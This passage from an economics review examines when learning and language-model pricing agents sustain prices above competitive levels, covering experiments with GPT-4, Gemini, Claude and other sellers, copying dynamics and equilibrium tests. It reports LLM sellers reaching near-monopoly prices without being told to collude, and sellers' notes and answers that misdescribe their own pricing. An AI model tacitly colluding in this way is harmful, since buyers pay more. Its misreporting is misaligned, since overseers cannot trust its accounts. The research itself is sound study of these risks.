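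### Where the two results part

Both papers study sellers that fit a straight line and leave out their rivals, and both find that prices above Nash come from prices having moved together. They differ in whether independent experiments continue. Let E be the total variation in a seller's past prices that comes from its own independent experiments, and J the variation that both sellers' prices share. In a symmetric market, r is roughly

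J / (J + E).

If experiments stop, E stops growing. J also stops growing once prices settle, so r and the error in the slope both stay above zero. If experiments continue at a constant rate, E grows in every round and r shrinks towards zero. If experiments fade, E and J can both grow slowly, and r can settle at many values.

Judging by this ratio, a high price also seems difficult to undo. If the sellers in the table keep their prices near 6 for a long time, J comes to about 41. Experiments of ±0.1 add only 0.01 to E per round, so they would need more than 4,000 rounds to bring r down to 0.5 and the price to 4.80. Experiments of ±1 would need a little over 40 rounds, but would cost each seller 2 per round, about 6% of its profit. Both would actually take longer, because J also grows as the prices fall together.

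Occasional bursts of experiments may not bring prices back to Nash either. Baek and colleagues prove that two sellers' prices always end in or on the edge of the region from which prices go above Nash. They conclude that sellers who start afresh with new experiments around those prices will end above Nash again.

### Experiments that coincide

Light and Wang's sellers never stop experimenting. They estimate demand only from their latest batch of data, so old joint price movements drop out of the estimate. If a seller doesn't observe its rival's price, r depends only on how closely the sellers' current experiments are related. In the example market, two sellers whose experiments are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5 would settle at 4.80, however long they kept experimenting. Prices converge to Nash if the experiments are independent or if sellers observe all their rivals' prices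 and include them in the estimate.

Sellers' experiments can coincide without coordination. Light and Wang point out that Amazon limits how often software can request data and update prices, which encourages sellers to change prices in batches at regular times. A software provider may update many clients' prices on the same schedule. Musolff found that repricing tools on Amazon often reset prices at night. Sales events such as Black Friday also move many prices at once.

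Coinciding experiments can push prices below Nash as well. Suppose two small sellers both watch a large one but not each other. Each small seller's experiments have a correlation of 0.6 with the large seller's and 0.2 with the other small seller's. After accounting for the large seller's price, a small seller's price and the other small seller's price are negatively related, with a coefficient of

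(0.2 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = −0.25.

Each small seller therefore overestimates how many buyers it would lose by raising its price, so watching one more rival can replace an upward error with a downward one.

Copying can also link prices. *Driven to Collusion* (Yang, Gao and Wang, 2026) studies sellers that estimate demand without their rivals' prices but also imitate those prices. According to Baek and colleagues' summary, continued independent experiments lead to Nash without imitation, but prices can rise above it when sellers also imitate each other. Imitate the best has the opposite effect in the example market, where copying the higher earner drives the price down from 4 to 3. A seller that copies prices while estimating demand makes its price move with its rival's, which raises r.

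Independent experiments can also coincide by chance. With 25 rounds of equally large experiments, r exceeds 0.4 about once in 40 tries, and a seller that relies on recent data will then overprice for a while. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) analyses two sellers that estimate linear demand by least squares and average over several models. Their prices converge to the competitive level in the long run, but both sellers repeatedly raise prices to collusive levels before cutting them again. An observer who saw only one of these episodes could mistake it for a lasting agreement.

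### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether experimentation removes niches among copying sellers, one could rerun Mitchell and Ackland's simulation with a small share of newcomers choosing any price at random. If niches exist only because of the starting prices, they should disappear. If the protected positions sustain them, bands of high prices should form below γ = ½ even when all sellers start near cost.

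For sellers that estimate demand, one could start with many copies of the example market in which both sellers ignore each other and have settled at a price of 6. One could then randomly assign each copy to one of four treatments.

| Treatment | Predicted price |
|---|---|
| No new experiments | Stays at 6 |
| A short burst of small independent experiments | Stays well above 4 |
| Lasting independent experiments | Falls towards 4 |
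| Lasting experiments with a correlation of 0.5, using only recent data | Falls to about 4.80 |

If prices stayed high while agents kept experimenting independently, failed learning would not be the explanation. A platform could run a similar test on real sellers by adding small random discounts, drawn separately for each seller.

The theories largely agree on these predictions, but not on whether firms would choose to keep experimenting. To test this, another group of markets should let sellers choose the size and timing of their own experiments and pay for them. Wu and Zeevi's argument implies that sellers will compete to experiment more, or start to model their rivals, and that prices will fall. If sellers instead stop experimenting once profits look good, Baek and colleagues' forecast of high prices is more likely to be right.

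## Whether language model sellers behave like simpler learners

Most of the learners considered so far follow an explicit update rule, so a theorem or a long simulation can show where they end up. A language model that sets prices has no such rule. Its weights stay the same from round to round and it keeps no memory between requests, so anything the seller has learned must be in the text that the firm's software sends with each request.

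Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, provided the first prominent evidence that such sellers can reach high prices. In every round, their software sent OpenAI's GPT-4 a text with five parts:

1. an instruction in plain language to maximise long-run profit;
2. the cost of a unit and a price above which nobody would buy;
3. a list of the last 100 rounds, with both sellers' prices and the seller's own sales and profit;
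4. the plans and insights that the model had written down in the previous round;
5. a request to explain its reasoning, rewrite these notes and name a price.

As a monopolist, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs when it could read its earlier notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the software erased them.

### High prices from an ordinary instruction

Fish and colleagues had two copies of this seller compete for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. The Nash price in that market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. The sellers could not communicate, and their instructions didn't mention the demand curve or that the rival was a program.

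The experiment compared two instructions, with 21 runs each. One included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above Nash under both. Profits came close to the monopoly level under the first instruction, while the average price under the second was 1.69, about halfway between Nash and monopoly. Fish and colleagues did 12 further runs with a line added to the second instruction, saying that earlier profit is better than later profit. This should lower prices if sellers weigh the gain from a price cut against later losses, but the average stayed at 1.69.

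The result holds for at least one model besides GPT-4. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first instruction, prices averaged 1.79.

An experiment tested whether the notes affected prices by resetting runs to an early round and replacing the notes with a sentence advising against a price war. The next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered it by about as much. The notes therefore influence prices, but the effects are much smaller than the gap between Nash and monopoly prices.

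Fish and colleagues also found signs of reward and punishment, since a seller tended to lower its price after its rival did, but the response was weak. Under the first instruction, a seller's price fell by about 0.10 for each 1.00 that its rival's had fallen in the previous round, and by 0.48 for each 1.00 that its own had fallen. These averages imply that if one seller permanently cut its price by 0.10, its rival would eventually lower its own price by only 0.02. Starting from the monopoly price, the cut would raise the first seller's profit by about 10%. A large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger reaction, but the average response is too weak to explain why neither seller undercuts.

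### What the seller sees

Buyers in that market regard the goods as imperfect substitutes. Bichler and colleagues asked whether high prices would survive if the cheapest seller made every sale instead. They used the market from their round robin of standard learners, where cost is 0.10, the ceiling is 0.36 and no Nash price exceeds 0.126. They ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two main set-ups, and each set-up competed against a copy of itself.

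| | Raw-history seller | Summary seller |
|---|---|---|
| History | Last 100 rounds, one line per round | Last 75 rounds, one line per price, with average profit and trend |
| Rival's prices | Shown | Hidden |
| Answer | One price | A probability for each of 21 prices |
| How often it decides | Every round | Every 25 rounds |
| Runs | 5 of 300 rounds | 10 of 2,000 rounds |
| Final market price | 0.322 | 0.113 |

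The raw-history sellers took 85% of the surplus that buyers and sellers share in this market, while the summary sellers took 5%. The difference in their instructions doesn't explain this gap, because summary sellers given the raw-history sellers' profit instruction, and deciding every 50 rounds, also ended at 0.113.

To find out which differences mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the market with imperfect substitutes and changed the raw-history seller piece by piece. The table gives the average price over the last 100 rounds of five runs, on the scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price.

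| Change to the raw-history seller | Price |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Picks from 21 prices | 1.09 |
| Gives a probability for each of 21 prices | 1.07 |
| Picks from 21 prices and sees only the last 5 rounds | 1.13 |
| Doesn't see the rival's price | 0.56 |
| Sees a summary | 0.53 |
| Sees a summary without the rival's price | 0.31 |
| Sees a summary without the rival's price and gives probabilities | 0.24 |
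| The same, but decides every 50 rounds | 0.14 |

Changing the information given to the sellers lowered prices a lot, but changing the form of their answers did not lower them at all. Shortening the history didn't lower prices either, so the way the history is organised seems to matter more than its length. A likely reason is that a seller can see from a list of rounds that its rival cut prices just after it did, while a table of average profits for each price hides the order of events.

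The notes changed in the same way. With raw histories and visible rival prices, 96% to 99% of them discussed the rival's reactions, price wars or similar matters, compared with 3% to 6% with summaries and hidden rival prices.

The samples are small. When Bichler and colleagues hid only the rival's price, the five runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, so their average is very uncertain. The summary was the only single change that lowered the price in every run. Even the figure in the last row is above Nash. It reflects only two decisions per seller in each run, because those sellers decide every 50 rounds.

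### A simple rule that prices like a summary seller

A summary seller has roughly the information of a bandit learner, and Bichler and colleagues found that a short formula could imitate it. The formula gives each price the score

recent profit at that price − 0.096 × (number of steps above the seller's most-used recent price),

where profit is a share of monopoly profit. (A further penalty for prices that failed to sell turned out to be close to zero.) The rule favours prices with high scores and sometimes tries one up to four steps higher. It also gives a weight of 55% to 60% to repeating its own recent prices.

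Bichler and colleagues replaced the language model with this rule in 70 simulated markets that they had not used to fit the rule. The rule's final average price differed from the language model's by 0.020 on average, or about one and a half price steps. The rule has no model of the rival, and it lowers its price more readily than it raises it. This is enough to reproduce the fall to Nash prices when two summary sellers compete.

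But the resemblance to standard learners is incomplete. Bichler and colleagues prove that the rule's regret would never shrink against some sequences of rival prices. They also do not propose the rule as a model of raw-history sellers, which sometimes rejected a profitable price cut because, according to the sellers' notes, it might lead the rival to charge less later.

### Beating slow learners

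Over 2,000 rounds, summary sellers earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit against four standard learners (Exp3, Blum and Mansour's method, UCB and PPO), with ten runs against each. They did this by charging less than their rivals, and had the lower price in 57% to 60% of the last 200 rounds. Market prices in those rounds averaged between 0.14 and 0.17.

This advantage depends on the opponents being far from settled. In the round robin, markets made up only of such learners typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Exp3 was also set to choose its price at random in 30% of rounds throughout, so it often charged a price that was easy to undercut. The experiment doesn't show whether the language model would stay ahead after 2,000 rounds.

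Opponents that can calculate what every price would have earned are harder to beat. Bichler and colleagues tested several such opponents, but against the raw-history seller and with only one run each.

| Opponent | Rounds | Language model's share of profit | Combined profit, as a share of monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 (bandit feedback) | 300 | 63% | 32% |
| PPO (own results only) | 230 | 66% | 38% |
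| Coin betting (full information) | 300 | 29% | 54% |
| Regret matching (full information) | 300 | 75% | 16% |
| Weighted fictitious play (full information) | 100 | 46% | 21% |

Coin betting, a regret-minimising method that needs no tuning, kept its price one or two steps below the language model's high price and took most of the profit. After about 200 rounds the language model stopped charging its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19. The language model's 75% share against regret matching overstates its success, because it earned most of that share at prices close to Nash. In the market with imperfect substitutes, five runs against regret matching ended almost exactly at Nash. One fast learner can thus be enough to remove the high prices that two raw-history sellers sustain together.

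### One seller holds the price and another sells below it

When Bichler and colleagues matched language models with different set-ups in the winner-takes-all market, one seller often held a high price while the other sold just below it. They call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest".

In one run, a raw-history seller competed against a seller that received summaries and gave probabilities, but decided every round and could see its rival's price. Prices were low and unstable for about 45 rounds, then both sellers moved to the top of the range. In the last 100 rounds, the raw-history seller always charged the ceiling of 0.36. The other seller charged the same price two thirds of the time and one step less otherwise, so it earned 66% of the profit.

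The raw-history seller accepted this and still earned about a third of monopoly profit, compared with the 5% it would have earned if both sellers had charged the highest Nash price.

In a second run, the summary-fed seller could not see its rival's price. The market price averaged 0.26 in the last 100 rounds, and the summary-fed seller had the lower price about three quarters of the time and earned 71% of the profit. The raw-history seller repeatedly undercut it to win back buyers and then returned to a high price, and the summary-fed seller followed these moves up and down.

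Neither run shows price niches. An expensive seller on Mitchell and Ackland's line has buyers that the cheap sellers cannot reach. In these two runs, every buyer can use both sellers, so the expensive one sells nothing until it matches or undercuts the other. It survives only because the market has no overhead or bankruptcies. The first run is better described as one shared high price with small, frequent undercuts. The second is closer to a price cycle, but one seller leads the market both up and down. In an Edgeworth cycle, the sellers take turns undercutting each other.

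A market of three raw-history sellers came closest to an Edgeworth cycle: its prices repeatedly fell towards the Nash price and jumped back up. But four such sellers all charged the price ceiling from round 74 on, and three-seller markets that mixed the two set-ups ended at or near the Nash price. Each market was run once, for 300 rounds, which is about two days at one price change every ten minutes. These runs show that the patterns can occur, but not how common they are or how long they last.

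### Markets with different language models

Competing firms may also use different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a version of Calvano and colleagues' market where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were the cheapest from each of four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning off or at its minimum. Each seller saw the last 20 rounds, including all prices, and its own short notes. Lee tested 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each, and counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

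| Sellers | Profit (0 = Nash, 1 = monopoly) | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
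| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Low profit doesn't always mean low prices. The four GPT sellers mostly drifted so far above the monopoly price that many buyers bought nothing.

The clearest result is that runs with a GPT seller rarely settled. Only 11 of 100 did, compared with 102 of 120 runs without one. The evidence on price levels is weaker. Mixed markets with Gemini tended to be more profitable than the average of the single-model markets for the same models, but in Lee's main test, none of the seven differences for mixed markets was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a secondary test, the market with one seller from each model was significantly less profitable than the average single-model market.

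Much depended on the first few rounds. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in all 220 of their cases, and Claude sellers opened at 2.50 in all 220 of theirs. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds, then almost stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. Retaliation this rare cannot do much to keep prices up. The sellers look more like the learners that settle at a high price because they have stopped trying other prices.

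In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned about 0.03 a round. A seller that cut its price to 2.00 alone would have earned about 0.49. These prices can't be the result of successful collusion, because the four sellers would have earned 0.20 each if they had all charged 2.05.

The markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers come closer to price niches than the anchor-and-harvest runs did. The Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Because the goods are imperfect substitutes, the more expensive sellers kept some buyers. The DeepSeek sellers earned more in 14 of 20 runs and tied in 5. But the price gap of 0.06 is small compared with the 0.72 between the Nash and monopoly prices, and it seems to last mainly because Gemini sellers seldom respond to being undercut.

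### Dividing products instead of prices

Language model sellers can also form product niches, as Kephart and colleagues' news brokers did. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had models choose how much of several goods to produce and found that they divided up the market. In Lee's summary, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents ran two firms that could each make two goods, and each firm had a cost advantage in one. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the good its rival could make more cheaply.

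To see why this can raise prices, suppose each good sells for 12 minus total output, and each firm makes one good at no cost and the other for 3 per unit.

| | Output of cheaper firm | Output of other firm | Price | Each firm's profit from both goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 5 | 2 | 5 | 29 |
| Divided market | 6 | 0 | 6 | 36 |

Either firm could gain 2.25 by returning to its rival's market with 1.5 units, so the division is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game. But if a firm's cost in its rival's market were 6 or more, it would stay out even in the Nash equilibrium. So a split along cost lines is evidence of restraint only when the cost difference is small enough that both firms would otherwise make both goods.

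Lee also summarises a 2026 follow-up by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other. Pairs from different providers divided the market about as much as identical pairs did. Forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but an external enforcement mechanism did. These experiments don't show whether sellers that set prices would divide products in the same way, because the firms in them choose quantities.

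### What the sellers write about their prices

A language model's notes can be badly wrong about its own pricing. In Lee's all-DeepSeek markets, half the runs settled near the Nash price and half well above it, but the notes described both outcomes as tacit collusion. The Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00 wrote that they were in a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. GPT sellers, which charged the highest prices in their own markets, used words related to collusion in only 0.1% of their notes.

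Asking the model is no more reliable. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion, and the answer was no.

Experiments that change one thing and rerun the market give better evidence. They show that notes about price wars have a small effect on prices, while the format of the price history can have a large one. The wording of the instruction also affects bidding in auctions, as well as pricing. When Fish and colleagues ran auctions with two GPT-4 bidders, average profits were 11.5% of the item's value with a reminder that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6%, close to the Nash outcome of zero, with a reminder that higher bids win more often.

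## What follows for groups of agents that copy one another

Agents can copy methods as well as prices. Managers copy each other's methods and call it "benchmarking" or "best practice", and a provider that retrains a pricing model on its users' results spreads whatever worked for some of them to the rest. The pricing results are relevant to such groups if a strategy's success depends on what the others do, because copying then changes the conditions that made the strategy successful. The results have little bearing on a strategy that works equally well whoever else uses it, such as a faster way to sort a list.

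### How copying thins out a group

In their 2008 model, Mitchell and Ackland gave each original seller a label, and every newcomer took the label of the seller it copied. The number of labels left shows how many original sellers still have descendants.

In markets with boom and bust, the number of labels fell exponentially to a handful. Each bust removes most of the expensive sellers, and copies of the few survivors fill the empty sites. In steady markets, the number fell roughly in inverse proportion to time, so after ten times as long, about a tenth as many labels remained.

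Even the slow decline is a real loss, and chance alone could produce it. If N agents copy each other at random and no strategy is better than another, about 2N/t of the original agents still have descendants after t generations. With 100,000 agents, that is about 2,000 after 100 generations and 200 after 1,000.

A count of lineages doesn't show how many different strategies a group has left. Franchises charging more than about 3 hardly changed their prices and only grew or shrank. Cheaper ones also changed their prices through copying errors, so two lineages could end up charging the same price.

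### Islands and old prices

Mitchell and Ackland tried two ways to damp the cycles. In one, they divided a market of 100,000 sites into five islands. A newcomer copied a seller from the whole market with probability c, and otherwise copied one from its own island. Buyers ignored the island boundaries.

When c was at most about 0.05, the islands cycled out of step. Each still had booms and busts, but the average price across the market was much steadier. At higher values of c, the islands moved together as if there were no boundaries between them. With five equal islands, a c of 0.05 means that only about 4% of newcomers copy a price from another island.

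This small amount of copying also lets an island recover from a crash. If all its expensive sellers go bankrupt, nobody there has a high price left to copy, but a newcomer can copy one from an island that is still booming. This works only while the islands boom and crash at different times, because if they all crash together, there may be no high price left to copy anywhere.

In the other experiment, each newcomer picked a seller at random and copied a random price from those charged at that seller's site over a fixed number of past rounds. The cycles continued when this memory covered up to about 30 rounds, weakened as it grew longer, and eventually disappeared. The market then split into several price bands again, much as it does when γ is low. Old information had the opposite effect among the Q-learning drivers that Carissimo and colleagues studied, where outdated estimates caused the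 cycles. So whether old information stabilizes a group depends on how its members use it.

Mitchell and Ackland consider longer memories better for overall prosperity because sellers hold more capital, but buyers also pay higher prices on average.

These experiments suggest that in other groups, a little copying between subgroups can restore lost strategies, while more can make the subgroups fail together. The 0.05 figure comes from one simulated market and may not hold elsewhere. The newcomers copied any surviving seller, rich or poor. A group that always copied its best performer would probably lose variety much faster, but the island experiment did not test that rule.

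### Whether others can exploit a copier

In an experiment, people played a quantity game against computer programs. On average they easily beat every program except the one that copied the most successful player. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) followed up by investigating whether agents that copy are easy to manipulate.

The paper pairs an imitator, which copies its opponent only after earning strictly less, with the toughest possible opponent. This opponent knows exactly what the imitator will do, is infinitely patient, and tries to maximise its total lead in profit. The opponent can extend its lead forever only if the game contains a set of choices like rock, paper and scissors, where every choice loses to another in the set.

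Price competition between imperfect substitutes has no such set in the standard linear model. In the example market, where a seller charging p against q sells 12 − 2p + q units, the difference between the two sellers' profits is

(12p − 2p²) − (12q − 2q²).

Each price thus has a fixed score: 0 for a price of 6, 10 for 5, 16 for 4 and 18 for 3, which is the highest. If the imitator starts at 6, an opponent that cuts straight to 3 gains a lead of 18. An opponent that cuts to 5, then 4, then 3 gains 10, then 6, then 2, which also adds up to 18. Once the imitator copies the price of 3, the opponent can gain no more.

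An opponent that cares about its own profit may not want to lead. When both charge 6, each earns 36. If the opponent cut its price to 4.5, it would earn 40.5 once, but then the imitator would copy the cut and each would earn 33.75. A patient opponent therefore keeps its price at 6. If both start at 3, though, the opponent cannot lead the imitator upward, because whoever raises its price earns less than the other.

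A small change to the copying rule can let an opponent's lead over an imitator grow without limit. Suppose the cheapest seller takes the whole market, costs are zero, and sellers can charge zero as well as the ten prices on the grid. If both sellers start at 1.0 and the imitator copies only when the opponent earned more, the opponent can undercut it nine times and build a lead of at most 4.5. But if the imitator also copies after a tie, the opponent can then drop to zero and go back up to 1.0. Both sellers earn nothing in these two rounds, so the imitator follows each move and the undercutting can start again. The opponent's lead grows by 4.5 every 11 rounds.

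The guarantee also fails in larger groups. In an example from Duersch and colleagues, two firms competing on quantity cooperate against one imitator. In every other round, one of them produces so much that the price falls below cost, while the other produces nothing. Producing nothing is then the most successful choice, so the imitator copies it, and its opponents split the monopoly profit in the next round.

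### Imitators and optimisers in one market

*Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* (Schipper, 2005) models a market in which sellers compete by choosing quantities and occasionally make mistakes. Some sellers copy the most successful seller, while others, the optimisers, choose the best reply to the other sellers' last outputs. Under fairly standard conditions, the imitators earn strictly more than the optimisers in the long run.

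The two-seller quantity market, where the price is 12 minus total output and costs are zero, shows why. Both sellers start at the Nash output of 4. The imitator produces 6 by mistake and earns 12 while the optimiser earns 8, so the imitator keeps producing 6. The optimiser's best reply is to cut its output to 3. The imitator then earns 18 and the optimiser 9. If the optimiser copied the output of 6 instead, the price would fall to zero.

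Schipper concludes that competition would drive optimisers out, contrary to Milton Friedman's argument that it favours firms that act as if they maximise profit. The result depends on sellers cutting back when a competitor expands, as they do in quantity competition. When sellers of substitutes compete on price, the best reply to a price cut is usually a smaller cut. The table compares the quantity example with the example market for prices, where an imitator has cut its price from the Nash level of 4 to 3.

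| Sellers choose | Imitator's choice | Optimiser's choice | Imitator's profit | Optimiser's profit | Profit of each at Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| Prices | 3 | 3.75 | 29.3 | 28.1 | 32 |

The imitator earns more than its rival in both markets, but it earns more than it would at Nash only in the quantity market. In the price market, two optimisers would each earn more than either seller in the mixed pair. A seller there would therefore think imitation successful if it compared its profit with its rival's, but not if it looked at pairs of optimisers in other price markets.

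Sellers may also change how they learn. In *Evolving Rules*, Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) let firms that compete on quantity switch between imitation and best response. A firm looks at the average profit each firm has earned since last switching rules, and the rule with the best record can spread. Apart from mistakes, firms adopt only rules that some firm already uses.

All firms end up using the same rule, either best response or imitation. If they make mistakes about rules less often than about output, then in the long run they produce the Nash output if all use best response and the competitive output if all imitate. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, imitators can also settle on many other shared outputs, sometimes including the collusive one.

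This contradicts Schipper's conjecture that only imitators would survive. The result depends on how firms keep records. Suppose two imitators have each produced 6 units for nine rounds and earned nothing. One then switches to best response by mistake, produces 3 and earns 9, while the other earns 18. The switcher's record covers only that round and averages 9. The imitator's covers all ten rounds and averages 1.8, so it may switch too, even though it has just earned twice as much. If it does, both move to the Nash output.

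In the price example, the same comparison favors switching, because the best responder's record would average 28.1 and the imitator's 27.2. But this is a single calculation, and Ding and colleagues' main theorem is about quantities.

### Several sellers with one model

Sellers that get their prices from the same AI model can act alike without watching each other. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers that always follow the advice of one language model. Before each round, the model is in either a high-price or a low-price mode, the same for both sellers. Each seller's advice independently matches that mode with probability ρ. The provider periodically retrains the model, making high-price advice more common if sellers who received it earned more on average.

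Suppose each seller earns 3 when both charge the high price and 2 when both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. The low price therefore earns more whatever the rival charges. The table shows what the provider sees when the two modes are equally common.

| Chance that advice matches the mode (ρ) | Average profit after high-price advice | Average profit after low-price advice |
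|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.28 | 2.72 |
| 90% | 2.73 | 2.27 |

At 90%, a seller told to charge the high price usually has a rival that was told the same, so high prices look more profitable than they are. Coupled Q-learners also overestimate high prices when they judge them mostly by rounds in which the rival charged the same price.

With these profits, the critical value of ρ is about 79%. When ρ is lower, the model always ends up advising low prices. When ρ is 90%, the outcome depends on the starting point. A model that starts in the high-price mode less than about 8% of the time moves to low prices, while any other model ends up in the high-price mode about 92% of the time. If the advice always matches the mode, any model that starts in the high-price mode some but not all of the time moves to high prices.

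Cao and Hu point out that firms often reduce randomness in a model's output to make it more reliable, which raises ρ. Retraining on larger batches also makes the outcome more predictable, because noise is less likely to push a model out of the high-price region. Quadrupling the batch size roughly halves the range of starting points from which chance decides the outcome.

The analysis is purely theoretical. It assumes that the provider sees both sellers' profits and doesn't correct for the link between their prices. A provider that estimated what one seller would earn if only that seller changed its price would find that the low price earned more.

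Using different models may not be enough to keep prices low. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes a market with two language models of different sizes, where the larger one held a high price and the smaller one followed.

### Strategies that work only with one partner

An agent's success may depend on its partner, so copying the agent alone may not reproduce that success. The frozen Q-learners, for example, lost their high prices when matched with agents they hadn't trained with. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found the same collapse and looked for its cause in the sellers' strategies. They found that pairs that had settled at the same high price reacted very differently to price cuts.

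Sellers that could see only their own last price reached high prices in fewer of the markets tested. Where they did, prices stayed high with new partners, and the sellers earned almost the same as with their training partners. Simple strategies may therefore be easier to copy. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms.

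Mixing partners during training can prevent some of the rise in prices. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) randomly assigned groups of four sellers to keep the same partners or to change them about every 50 rounds. A Q-learning table effectively set each seller's price. Keeping the same partners raised average profit during training by 27% of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit, and profit was higher in all 20 paired comparisons.

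The difference at the end of training was 52% of the gap when sellers could not see their rivals' prices, and so could not punish a cut, but 15% when they could see them, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In a simpler version, one permanent partner raised profit by 23% of the gap compared with full mixing, while about three raised it by only 5%, also indistinguishable from zero. Facing a single rival therefore seems to matter more than how long a pairing lasts.

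These results come from simulated markets with two sellers each. A further test used untrained language models whose prompts left out the rival's price. Two Qwen models earned more with a fixed partner, but Mistral and OLMo models did not.

### Four tests for a group that has settled

A group that has stopped changing may be in equilibrium or in a state that will eventually end. No single test distinguishes these cases, but four tests together narrow the possibilities.

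| Test | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Start from different prices | Same outcome | The outcome doesn't depend on the starting point, but may not be an equilibrium |
| | Different outcomes | There are several lasting states |
| Enlarge the group | The state lasts much longer | Chance events probably end it |
| | It lasts about as long | Something other than rare chance events probably ends it |
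| Rematch trained agents | Behavior stays the same | It doesn't depend on particular partners |
| | Behavior changes | It may depend on particular partners |
| Compute the best deviation | No agent can gain | The strategies are in equilibrium |
| | Some agent can gain | They are not, however long they last |

The first test should rerun the whole learning process. Most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's frozen pairs returned to the same prices from every starting point, but nearly all failed the deviation test. A game can have several equilibria, so different outcomes don't rule out equilibrium.

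Chance is more likely to wipe out a strategy in a small group. Suppose each expensive seller has a 10% chance of surviving a bust, independently of the others. If there are ten such sellers, all of them will fail in about one bust in three. If there are a hundred, that will happen in only about one bust in 38,000. A large simulation could therefore make a temporary state look permanent.

The test is clearest when the group grows but each agent keeps the same number of rivals, as happens when one lengthens Mitchell and Ackland's line. Adding sellers to a single market changes the incentive to undercut as well as the size of the group. Lee notes that most studies of algorithmic collusion use only two sellers, so there is little evidence on larger groups.

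Rematching experiments need a comparison group, because some of the lost profit may come from meeting anyone new. Arslan and colleagues found that sellers trained with changing partners also lost profit against strangers. They lost 18% of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit, compared with 28% for sellers trained with one partner, a difference that could be due to chance. A price collapse after rematching also doesn't rule out that the original pairs were in equilibrium, because two pairs can sustain the same price with incompatible strategies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices collapsed just as far when they matched sellers from different pairs that had settled at the same price.

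The equivalent on Mitchell and Ackland's line would be to move all surviving sellers to random sites. If the price bands persisted or formed again, they would not depend on a particular arrangement of cheap and expensive neighbours.

Only the deviation test addresses equilibrium directly. It has to consider every plan an agent could follow and how the others would later react. Forcing one price cut and watching the rival is a poor substitute, because a rival that isn't punishing the cut may also lower its price. In the example market, a cut from 5 to 4 lowers the rival's best reply from 4.25 to 4. Arslan and colleagues estimate that when the rival can see the cut, such ordinary replies account for a third to a half of what looks like punishment in their market.

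An exact calculation is practical for a frozen Q-learner with 225 situations in its table. For a language model that reads a long history, researchers can usually only search for more profitable plans. Finding one shows that the group is not in equilibrium, but an unsuccessful search leaves the question open.
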